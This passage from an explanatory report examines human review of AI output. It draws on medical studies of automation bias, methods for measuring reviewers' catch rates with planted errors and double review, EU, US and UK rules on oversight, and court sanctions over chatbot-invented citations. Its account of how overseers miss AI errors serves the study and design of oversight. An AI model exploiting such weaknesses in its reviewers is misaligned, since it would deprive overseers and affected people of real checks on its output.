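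The last column of the table applies the break-even formula to these results. If the share of wrong suggestions is above the value in that column, a review at these rates would reduce the number of errors.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Break-even share of wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
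| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. They also disagreed with about 18% of the right suggestions, which is why the break-even shares are high. A rating counted as wrong even if it was only one BI-RADS category away from the reference, so a reviewer giving a yes or no would probably reject fewer right answers.

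These results show that wrong suggestions are much worse than right ones, but not how they compare with no suggestion. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not tested the radiologists without the system. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the system was simulated, that its error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

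A trial in which doctors received written advice from a language model is closer to the work of a licensing office. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) published its protocol as *Trust or Verify?*, and the results are in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, all registered in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

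The physicians with sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 20. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of both groups chose to consult ChatGPT. The course did not fully protect the physicians who took it, but the trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the course helped. The age of the model, ChatGPT-4o, matters little here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

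Neither experiment compares wrong advice with no advice. Kücking and colleagues made that comparison in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below participants' unaided accuracy, while correct ones raised the probability of an accurate decision "by a factor of ten". A probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold, so the figure presumably refers to odds. Odds of 1 to 1 would then become 10 to 1, raising the probability from 50% to about 91%.

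A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, compared nine readers' assessments of 20 brain scans with and without software. When the software marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers. It stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists chose the right next step in 84% of breast cases when the estimates were correct and 67% when they were wrong. Accuracy dropped markedly among early trainees but remained stable among advanced trainees. An office that assigns review to its newest staff may therefore be choosing the people who catch the fewest errors.

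When a system makes an omission error, the people using it can perform worse than they would without it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The study was small, and its cases contained far more AI errors than normal. But compliance screening may carry a similar risk, because an official who sees that the software has cleared a firm may check it less carefully than one who hasn't seen a software result.

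### Evidence that reviewers resist

People who agree with wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it, so agreement alone does not prove automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens in 260 consultations between 13 family doctors and simulated patients. An AI system made suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some. When the suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases with the system visible and 38.8% with it hidden. This 17-point difference could be due to chance. Across all cases, showing the suggestions raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed a correct diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%.

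People may also trust human advice as much as AI advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy to a similar degree whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. People might therefore still accept wrong advice if it came from a confident senior colleague instead of a chatbot.

The largest study to look for copying found no sign that specialists copied a chatbot's reports. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, 2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist directly. The chatbot sent the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. A classification program did little better than chance at identifying, from the 111 specialists' notes, which patients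 had used the chatbot.

This is reassuring about everyday use, but it doesn't give a catch rate, because nobody planted errors in the reports. If a specialist copied a suggestion that matched what they would have decided anyway, the notes wouldn't show it. The reports agreed with the specialists' diagnoses in 66.7% of cases, and most of the other cases had no written diagnosis to compare. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report. They had the patient in front of them as a separate source of information, whereas a reviewer in a licensing office may have only the question and the draft answer.

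MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a study of skin disease diagnosis, also reports that incorrect assistance did not mislead primary care providers. Non-experts, however, trusted language models' explanations whether they were right or wrong.

The opposite failing, rejecting good advice, also matters to the formula. In an early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. According to Sánchez, their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the other half, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the model's advantage disappeared, but the physicians with access may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* cites a second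 trial, on treatment decisions, in which access to a model improved physicians' performance, but not beyond that of the model alone. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the gap between a model and the person overseeing it may be wider with current models. If so, the person has more chances to overrule a correct answer.

The participants in these experiments were health professionals, so the results can't be used as catch rates for lawyers, examiners or compliance staff. Checking an answer against a written rule may be easier than judging a shadow on a scan. But radiologists look for a limited set of abnormalities, while a legal answer may be wrong because of a rule in a document the reviewer has never opened.

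### Whether reviewers improve with practice

Reviewers may not learn which of a system's outputs to distrust, even with feedback. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with physicians who treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, which had 105 participants after exclusions, 70% of treated patients recovered whatever their label, compared with 20% of untreated ones. The physicians saw the result after every decision and still generally trusted the labels. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians did not notice.

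This may be partly because people who believe a label act on it and so see less evidence against it. A physician who rarely treats "barely sensitive" patients sees few of them recover. Similarly, an office that refuses every applicant its software flags never finds out which of them would have complied. Most licensing reviewers would also learn more slowly than these physicians, because the consequences of a wrong answer appear months later, if at all.

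Long use of a system may weaken the skill that review depends on. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They found growths that can become cancerous in 28.4% of bowel examinations before their centres introduced AI detection, and in 22.4% of unaided examinations in the three months afterwards. The study was not randomized, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop. An office can check for the same effect by occasionally having reviewers answer some questions without the chatbot.

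### Judging before seeing the answer

Reviewers who decide before seeing the model's answer can compare it with their own instead of just looking for reasons to reject it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. Physicians showed the same effect, especially when they started with a language model's explanation.

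In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography*, participants gave a diagnosis before and after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the feedback would improve overall accuracy if the AI was right more than about a quarter of the time. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so these figures don't show how much making a diagnosis first protected participants from the AI's errors.

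When reviewers answer every question themselves before seeing the chatbot's answer, they lose most of the time it was meant to save. This method suits decisions where accuracy is worth the extra work, such as marking a script near the pass mark. It also records how often reviewers change their answer to match the chatbot's. If they do so nearly every time the two differ, the office can see that they are deferring to it.

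### Two independent reviewers

A second reviewer can catch errors that the first one misses. If each catches 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 16% of the errors (40% of 40%). But two reviewers will also object to more correct answers than one would, so the result depends on how disagreements are settled. The table uses the same 1,000 drafts with 50 errors. In its last row, a third person settles every objection and is right 90% of the time.

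| Rule | Errors that remain | Right answers overturned | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 9.5 | 29.5 |
| Two, and either can overturn | 8 | 18.9 | 26.9 |
| Two, and both must object | 32 | 0.1 | 32.1 |
| Two, and a third person settles objections | 12.2 | 1.9 | 14.1 |

A second reviewer helps little under the first two of these rules for pairs. Most of the improvement comes from the third person, who has to review only about 61 drafts.

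Real reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose that half of the 50 errors are easy and each reviewer catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer catches 30%. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall, but together they miss 12.5 errors instead of 8. The second reviewer also has to work without seeing the first one's verdict, because wrong advice from a person can mislead as much as wrong advice from a machine. A single expert reviewed California's AI-written bar questions. Even a flawed second review would have given some information about how reliable the first was, which one review alone can't provide.

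The overlap between two reviewers can be used to estimate the total number of errors, including those both missed. If each finds 30 errors and 18 are the same, the second reviewer caught 60% of the first one's errors. If the second reviewer caught 60% of all the errors too, the total is 50. This estimate is too low when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. With the easy and hard errors above, the overlap would be about 22.5, and the estimate would be 40.

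Breast screening has the best evidence on replacing some of this double work with software. Sánchez reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings, a sign of missed cases, were no more common. This is strong evidence for a narrow visual task in which a radiologist can look directly at the spot the software marks.

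### Planted errors

An office can't calculate its catch rate from a log of overturned answers. In the opening example, the log would list about 40 objections, 10 of them mistaken, but not the 20 errors the reviewer missed. To measure the rate, the office can add answers it knows are wrong to the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer rejects. It should also add answers it has verified as right, to measure how often the reviewer overturns those.

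A test with few planted errors gives only a rough estimate of the share a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 30 out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 46% to 72%. To show that they overturn fewer than 1% of right answers, the reviewer must check 299 answers verified as correct and object to none, by the same calculation as for a chatbot.

The planted errors also need to be as hard to spot as real ones, so the best source is wrong answers the chatbot gave in earlier tests. If planted errors are much more frequent than real ones, reviewers may become more watchful than usual, which would make the measured catch rate too high. The office must remove every planted error before an answer reaches a user.

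The medical experiments measured how well people catch planted errors. They did not test whether knowing that errors may be planted keeps reviewers more alert, though that seems plausible.

### Warnings and source checks

A warning can direct a reviewer's attention to the answers that need checking. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's score on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on three other language models' ratings of the recommendation's accuracy. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

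Errors that researchers insert may be easier for other models to detect than errors that models make, because models often make the same mistakes, as they did on the Colombian benchmark. A traffic light based on such models could show green on the errors they share, and a reviewer who had learned to trust it might then look less closely than before. An office would have to test the light on the chatbot's own mistakes.

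Links to sources help by letting the reviewer compare a claim with the text of a rule. Explanations written by the model are less useful. Liu and colleagues report that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. In the skin disease study, clinicians did best with the system's prediction alone, and non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague. The quoted passage and its date would probably help a reviewer more than a paragraph arguing that the answer is correct.

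A reviewer who carefully compares an answer with the passage it cites will still miss some errors, such as the 30-day appeal deadline in the case against a federal department. To catch these, the reviewer has to determine from the facts of the question which rule applies, and that is most of the work of answering the question.

### Limits on workload

A reviewer who spends six minutes on each answer can check 70 in a seven-hour day. If a manager expects 200, the reviewer has about two minutes for each and has to skip part of the check. The easiest step to skip is looking for a rule that the draft doesn't mention, because nothing in the draft shows that the reviewer skipped it.

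Van Zyl reports that automation bias is more common under time pressure, and Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue and heavy caseloads. These findings support limiting reviewers' workloads but don't establish what the limit should be. An office can set its own by measuring the share of planted errors that reviewers catch at several workloads and finding where that share starts to fall. Short review times are also a warning sign, and they are easier to measure. If the median review takes 20 seconds for an answer with three statutory citations, at least half the reviews are too short for anyone to have read the statutes.

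### When checking takes as long as answering

Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helped in breast screening and bowel examinations because doctors could check its output easily, by looking only at the marked spot. Checking an open-ended diagnosis requires much the same reasoning as making one. The hypothesis fits an older finding, cited by Liu and colleagues, that people defer more to automated advice when it is harder to verify. Checking legal advice is often more like checking an open-ended diagnosis.

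AI assistance can make the work take longer. In Cusacovich and colleagues' simulation, consultations took 10.7% longer with the system. Gilbert + Tobin's *How typos can change your AI medical diagnosis*, a law firm's commentary, describes an experiment in which radiologists also took longer with AI predictions. The researchers concluded that either the AI or the radiologist should decide each case alone.

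Whether a chatbot saves time depends on how long a proper check takes. If v is the time to check a draft, a is the time to answer from scratch, and r is the share of drafts that the reviewer rejects and has to redo, the average time per question is

v + r × a

Suppose an official needs 20 minutes to answer from scratch and rejects 4% of drafts, as in the opening example. Redoing those adds an average of 0.8 minutes per question, so the chatbot saves time only if a check takes less than 19.2 minutes. A five-minute check would save about 14 minutes per question. But if the office measured the 60% catch rate on 20-minute checks, that rate may not hold for five-minute ones.

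Some answers are harder to check than others. An official can confirm that a permit costs $75 by looking at the fee schedule, but confirming that a business needs no further licence means establishing that no city, state or federal rule requires one, which a single link can't prove. An answer of "not allowed" usually rests on one rule that the reviewer can read, though an exemption may exist elsewhere. Answers that wrongly say something is allowed are therefore often the hardest errors to find by checking sources, and in many settings they are also the most harmful.

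If checking an answer properly takes as long as writing one, an office can have staff answer first and use the chatbot as a second opinion, which takes more time but may catch staff errors. It can restrict the chatbot to questions that a single passage answers, such as fees, forms and opening hours, and leave the rest to people. Or it can release the chatbot's answers unreviewed if the tested error rate is low enough and the law permits it. Having staff approve each answer in thirty seconds takes less time than the first two options, but it catches few of the errors that need research to find.

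## What the law requires of human review

Several laws require a person to take part in certain decisions or to answer for the result, even if an office finds human review slow or unreliable. Each law can be judged by whether it sets an error rate, whether it gives the reviewer the power and time to disagree with the system, and whom it holds liable for mistakes.

### Which systems the EU counts as high-risk

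The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules. It imposes duties on the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The duties on human oversight and accuracy apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk, and the areas most relevant to licensing and compliance exams are education and vocational training, employment, and essential public services.

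The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the list with examples, some of which appear below.

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Software that proposes grades for exams that count towards a final result | Yes |
| Software that watches for cheating during a training institution's certification exam | Yes |
| A tool that checks a teacher's finished exam for ambiguous wording | No |
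| Software that scores and ranks job applicants | Yes |
| A chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about one person's claim for care benefits | Yes |
| A tool that gives an official general references to the law on benefits | No |
| A university chatbot that gives the public general information about admission | No |

The same language model could run both tools for benefits officials. It is high-risk when its answers concern a particular claim and influence the official's decision, even though the official remains responsible for it.

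Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the high-risk list. A provider can claim an exemption only if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment without influencing its substance. A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance or reliability. Providers assess for themselves whether they qualify, but the European Commission wants them to read the exemptions narrowly because the high-risk rules protect fundamental rights.

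It is less certain whether licensing exams are on the list. According to the Commission's draft, the education entries cover only systems used in or for educational and vocational training institutions, including private and adult education. A law school's final exam clearly fits, but an exam run by a bar examining board that teaches nobody may not. A court could read the entry on evaluating "learning outcomes" more broadly than the Commission does, because that entry mentions such institutions only in a clause about steering people's learning (reproduced by Limante, 2026, in *AI in Education*).

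The draft also treats study software that people choose to use as high-risk if it leads to a credential that public authorities recognise, because the credential affects their careers. That reasoning applies even more strongly to a licensing exam. The employment entry covers "access to self-employment", but the draft's examples concern clients choosing contractors rather than boards issuing licences. An examining body would be prudent to assume that the Act covers AI marking. DLA Piper (2026) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

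AI systems that write exam questions may be exempt from the high-risk rules. The European Commission's examples of exempt systems include a tool that generates questions for a teacher to use in judging whether a student is ready for a course. The exemption might not cover a system that also writes the answer key, because that system has more influence on who passes, but none of the published examples addresses that case.

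Much of the advice and screening discussed so far also seems to fall outside the list. The public-service entry concerns benefits and services such as healthcare, social security and housing support, and a food cart permit is none of these. A chatbot like New York City's would probably not be high-risk in Europe. However, the Act's transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026, generally require providers to let people know they are dealing with an AI system. Software that screens only companies isn't covered by the entries about evaluating individual people. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet a legal duty to detect money laundering isn't acting for the police, so its system isn't high-risk under the law-enforcement entry either.

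However, the law could cover a firm's own compliance quiz, because the employment entry includes systems that evaluate workers or inform decisions about promotion and dismissal. Software that marks a yearly quiz on money laundering probably fits if staff who fail may lose their jobs.

### What a human overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* (version of 27 July 2026) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output and notice when it malfunctions. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any output, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias.

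Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An examiner who needs a manager's permission to change a mark would probably lack the authority. An examiner who may change any mark but has only 20 seconds per script has too little time to find reasons to disagree. That examiner arguably lacks "support", but the Act sets no minimum time or maximum workload.

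*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises the uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider can add an on-screen warning about automation bias, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer gets. Awareness of the bias may also achieve little by itself. The physicians who followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically.

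The Act requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This rule does not cover failing exam marks, so an examining body can satisfy the text of Article 14 with one marker, though it may choose to use two.

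The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, consistent performance, and a statement of the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. It sets no error rate and does not make any particular test compulsory, though the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

Article 15 requires providers to state their system's accuracy, which gives buyers a figure to check against their own tests. But it does not expressly require separate rates for false positives and false negatives, or a separate accuracy figure for trick questions. A provider could declare 95% accuracy without revealing that its system wrongly passes a third of incompetent candidates. A careful buyer would ask for the separate rates and write them into the contract.

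Providers and deployers that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large firms. However, the Act gives a wrongly failed candidate no claim for damages. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers injury, property damage and lost data but not purely financial loss, so a candidate who lost a year's income would have to rely on national law.

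### When the EU rules start

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them shortly before that date. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses in Annex III, which include exams, employment and public benefits. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, take effect on 2 August 2028.

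The Commission had proposed a flexible start date for the duties that depended on when technical standards were ready. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, Parliament and the member states' governments chose fixed dates instead. Organisations therefore know when the duties begin, but they may have to meet them before there are standards for measuring accuracy or testing oversight.

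Systems already on the market before the relevant date can be exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. A new language model in a marking system might count as such a change. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest (datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*). A private certification body could in principle keep using an old system for longer.

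The delay also gives deployers time to collect evidence of human oversight. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams tend to offer an organisational chart as proof. A chart identifies the reviewer but doesn't show what they reviewed or whether they ever disagreed with the system. Records of how often reviewers catch deliberately planted errors would be much better evidence.

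### When a score becomes the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Failing someone on a licensing exam would almost certainly have such an effect. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own account and contest the result.

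Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a person's involvement is enough to avoid Article 22 only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. The ICO's draft test for meaningful involvement in the UK is similar. Neither sets a minimum review time, but a reviewer who spends seconds on a long file can hardly have considered all of it.

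In December 2023, the Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a case where a person made the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sells this score to banks. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it had calculated the score. It argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision.

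The Court rejected that argument and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

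The ruling could affect companies that sell AI marking or compliance scores. Suppose a contractor's software marks a licensing exam and the examining body turns every mark into a pass or fail. The examining body can't avoid Article 22 by having an official sign the list of results, and the contractor may be making an automated decision too. The Court's wording refers to contracts, so applying it to licences is an inference, but without that extension exam candidates would face the same gap in protection.

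No percentage defines "draws strongly." If reviewers depart from a score in only 1% of cases, they may be approving it automatically, or the score may be right 99% of the time. An organisation cannot tell which from a log of decisions, but it can find out by planting errors and measuring how many the reviewers catch. It therefore has a legal reason to run this test if it wants to show that its reviewers exercise judgement.

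The GDPR offers a wrongly failed candidate more than the AI Act does, because a person harmed by a breach can claim compensation, including for financial loss. But it protects only individuals, so a company that loses its licence because of an automated decision has no rights under Article 22.

### Lawyers and the duty to verify

The main US rules for lawyers place responsibility on the person who uses the system. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association (ABA) applied its model rules of professional conduct to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers must protect client information, check the tool's output, supervise staff who use it, and understand its limits well enough to use it competently. The opinion is advisory, but most states base their binding rules on the ABA's model rules.

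The amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not need to review every contract manually if they have already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set and found them accurate. This is close to the sampling method described earlier, but the opinion gives no sample size or acceptable error rate. A lawyer who checked 20 contracts and found no mistakes could still be using a tool that makes mistakes on more than one in ten.

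Courts are stricter about documents that lawyers file. Taranukhin and Shwartz introduce the problem of legal hallucination with *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One did the research, and the other signed the filing without checking it. They stood by the decisions even after the airline's lawyers and the court had failed to find them. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires whoever signs a filing to make a reasonable inquiry into its legal basis. He did not object to lawyers using a reliable AI tool for help.

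A similar failure occurred in *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), even though the lawyers used specialist software and a second law firm was involved. A lawyer in California used Google Gemini and two legal research products, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, to produce an outline, then sent it to colleagues at another firm. They put its contents into a brief without knowing AI had produced them. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited authorities did not exist. Nobody at either firm had checked the citations. The court-appointed official who discovered this ordered the firms to pay about $31,100.

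The problem continued into 2026. Taranukhin and Shwartz cite recent reports of court filings and proposed orders that contain misstatements, misattributed authority or invented cases. A court can discover that a case is invented with a simple search, but both the lawyer and the judge may fail to notice that a real case is cited for the wrong rule. Sanctions are therefore a poor guide to how often lawyers submit AI errors.

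Under the duty to verify, lawyers can always reject a model's answer because nobody can force them to sign, but the duty doesn't guarantee them time to check it. A junior lawyer whose firm expects a brief within two hours is in much the same position as the examiner with 20 seconds for each script, although the firm may also face sanctions.

### Legal services without a lawyer

US states restrict the practice of law to licensed lawyers. A company that sells individual legal advice through a chatbot may therefore break the rules on unauthorised practice, while one that publishes general legal information normally does not. The boundary varies by state. These rules concern who gives the advice rather than how accurate it is, so selling advice from a very accurate chatbot could be unlawful even though a lawyer is allowed to use a much less accurate one.

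Consumer law comes closer to requiring evidence of accuracy. The U.S. Federal Trade Commission alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's. The commission's order, finalized in February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and prohibited it from claiming to perform like a real lawyer without adequate evidence. The same requirement does not apply to a company that makes no such claim.

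In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a law firm in England and Wales built around AI. The firm can help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Its system drafts letters and court documents and guides the client through the process.

Before approving the firm, the regulator examined how it would check quality, keep client information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. The system may not propose case law, because the regulator considers this high-risk for language models. It must have the client's approval before taking any step. Named solicitors remain accountable for its output and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry the same minimum insurance as other law firms.

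The ban on case law works even if a reviewer is inattentive, and it prevents one of the errors that has embarrassed lawyers most. Client approval is weaker protection, because a plumber can notice a wrong invoice amount on a claim form but probably not that the claim relies on the wrong deadline. The regulator announced no maximum error rate, so a client can't compare Garfield with a human solicitor on that basis. But the client can claim against an insured firm, which users of a general chatbot usually can't do.

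### Financial supervision and state laws

FINRA, which oversees US securities brokers, reminded firms in a June 2024 notice that its rules apply whatever technology they use. A firm must have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the law. If it uses generative AI in that system, its procedures should address the model's reliability and accuracy. The firm remains responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, even if it bought the chatbot from someone else.

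FINRA requires a qualified supervisor to approve most material before it goes to more than 25 retail investors, but lets firms review individual correspondence according to risk. Firms must work out which rule applies to a chatbot's messages based on their content and audience. A chatbot that writes a new answer for each customer may therefore get less prior review than a standard leaflet, although it could repeat the same mistake to thousands of people.

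State laws on automated decisions are narrower than the EU's. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants and workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and has prohibited uses with a discriminatory effect. It does not require a human reviewer. Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect.

California's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions about matters such as employment, education and lending. Businesses that use it have until 1 January 2027 to comply with duties that include telling people beforehand and, with some exceptions, letting them opt out. The duties don't apply if the output is reviewed by a person who knows how to interpret it, considers it together with other relevant information,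 and has the authority to change the decision. The regulations apply to commercial businesses, so they don't govern a state licensing board's own exam.

None of these American or European rules sets a numerical error rate or a minimum time for review.

| Rule | What it requires on accuracy | Who can reject the output | Who answers for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk uses | An "appropriate" level, which the provider declares | The deployer's overseers | Provider and deployer, through fines |
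| GDPR Article 22 | No stated level | A reviewer with authority to change the decision | The organisation that decides, possibly including the one that produces the score |
| US lawyers' duties | Checking that suits the tool and task | The lawyer | The lawyer, and sometimes the firm |
| FINRA supervision | Procedures that address reliability | Supervisors whom the firm appoints | The firm, and sometimes its supervisors |
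| California privacy regulations | No stated level | A reviewer with authority, if the business wants to avoid the duties | The business |
| Garfield's authorisation | Quality checks and no case law | The client and the firm's solicitors | Named solicitors and their insured firm |

Lawmakers may have good reason not to set a single maximum error rate, since it would be too strict for some questions or too lenient for others. A 2% error rate could be acceptable for opening hours but intolerable for appeal deadlines. A law could still require each organisation to choose a limit, publish it and show that its system and reviewers meet it. The AI Act comes closest to this with its declaration of accuracy, but that declaration covers the system's accuracy, not the accuracy of the result after human review.

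### The objection that oversight excuses bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are largely unable to do this job because they follow wrong advice, override good advice and judge an algorithm's quality badly. He also argues that having a reviewer makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed system and to blame an official when it goes wrong.

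New York City kept its faulty chatbot online and told users to double-check the answers, which left the public to find its errors. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a specialist named Walter makes a similar criticism of corporate practice. Walter complains that too many people see oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone looks over its output.

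Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that any proposed form of oversight works. The public would review that justification before the agency could go ahead. This would prevent an agency from treating a reviewer's name on a form as a safeguard. It would also take time and money, and a small licensing office that couldn't afford the studies might keep a slow manual service with errors of its own.

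The AI Act does not rely on reviewers alone. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after providers have met the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy and risk management. Under the Commission's draft, a provider also cannot escape those requirements by adding a human reviewer. This answers much of Green's objection for high-risk systems. The objection still holds for systems outside the high-risk rules, which probably include a chatbot that answers questions about business permits. The GDPR and California's regulations give organisations a reason to add a reviewer, because sufficient human involvement takes a decision outside their rules on automated decisions.

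A reviewer can also do things that an error rate does not measure, such as listening to an applicant explain that a document was missing or that two people share a name, and considering facts the system never received. People may reasonably want this even if the reviewer catches few errors unaided. This supports a human appeal more strongly than it supports having someone approve every answer in advance, because an appeal starts with a specific objection from the person who knows the facts best.

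Regulators could also test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how effective reviewers are. A checklist can confirm that an override button exists and that the reviewer has been trained, while an experiment can show whether the reviewer uses the button when the system is wrong. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", which gives a regulator some basis for demanding such evidence, but it does not specify the test or the passing result.

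## AI in writing and marking exams

ChatGPT drafted 29 of the 200 multiple-choice questions on California's February 2025 bar exam. People reviewed every question before the exam, but many they approved performed badly. The California State Auditor's report of July 2026 traces the questions from their source to their effect on candidates' scores, so readers can see what each stage of the review missed.

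### Why California used AI-written questions

The State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers, was running out of money for admissions and hoped to save some by letting candidates take the bar exam at home. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which had supplied its multiple-choice questions, doesn't allow remote use of them, so the State Bar hired Kaplan, a test-preparation company, to write new ones. They signed the contract in August 2024, six months before the exam, whereas the NCBE may take up to three years to develop a question.

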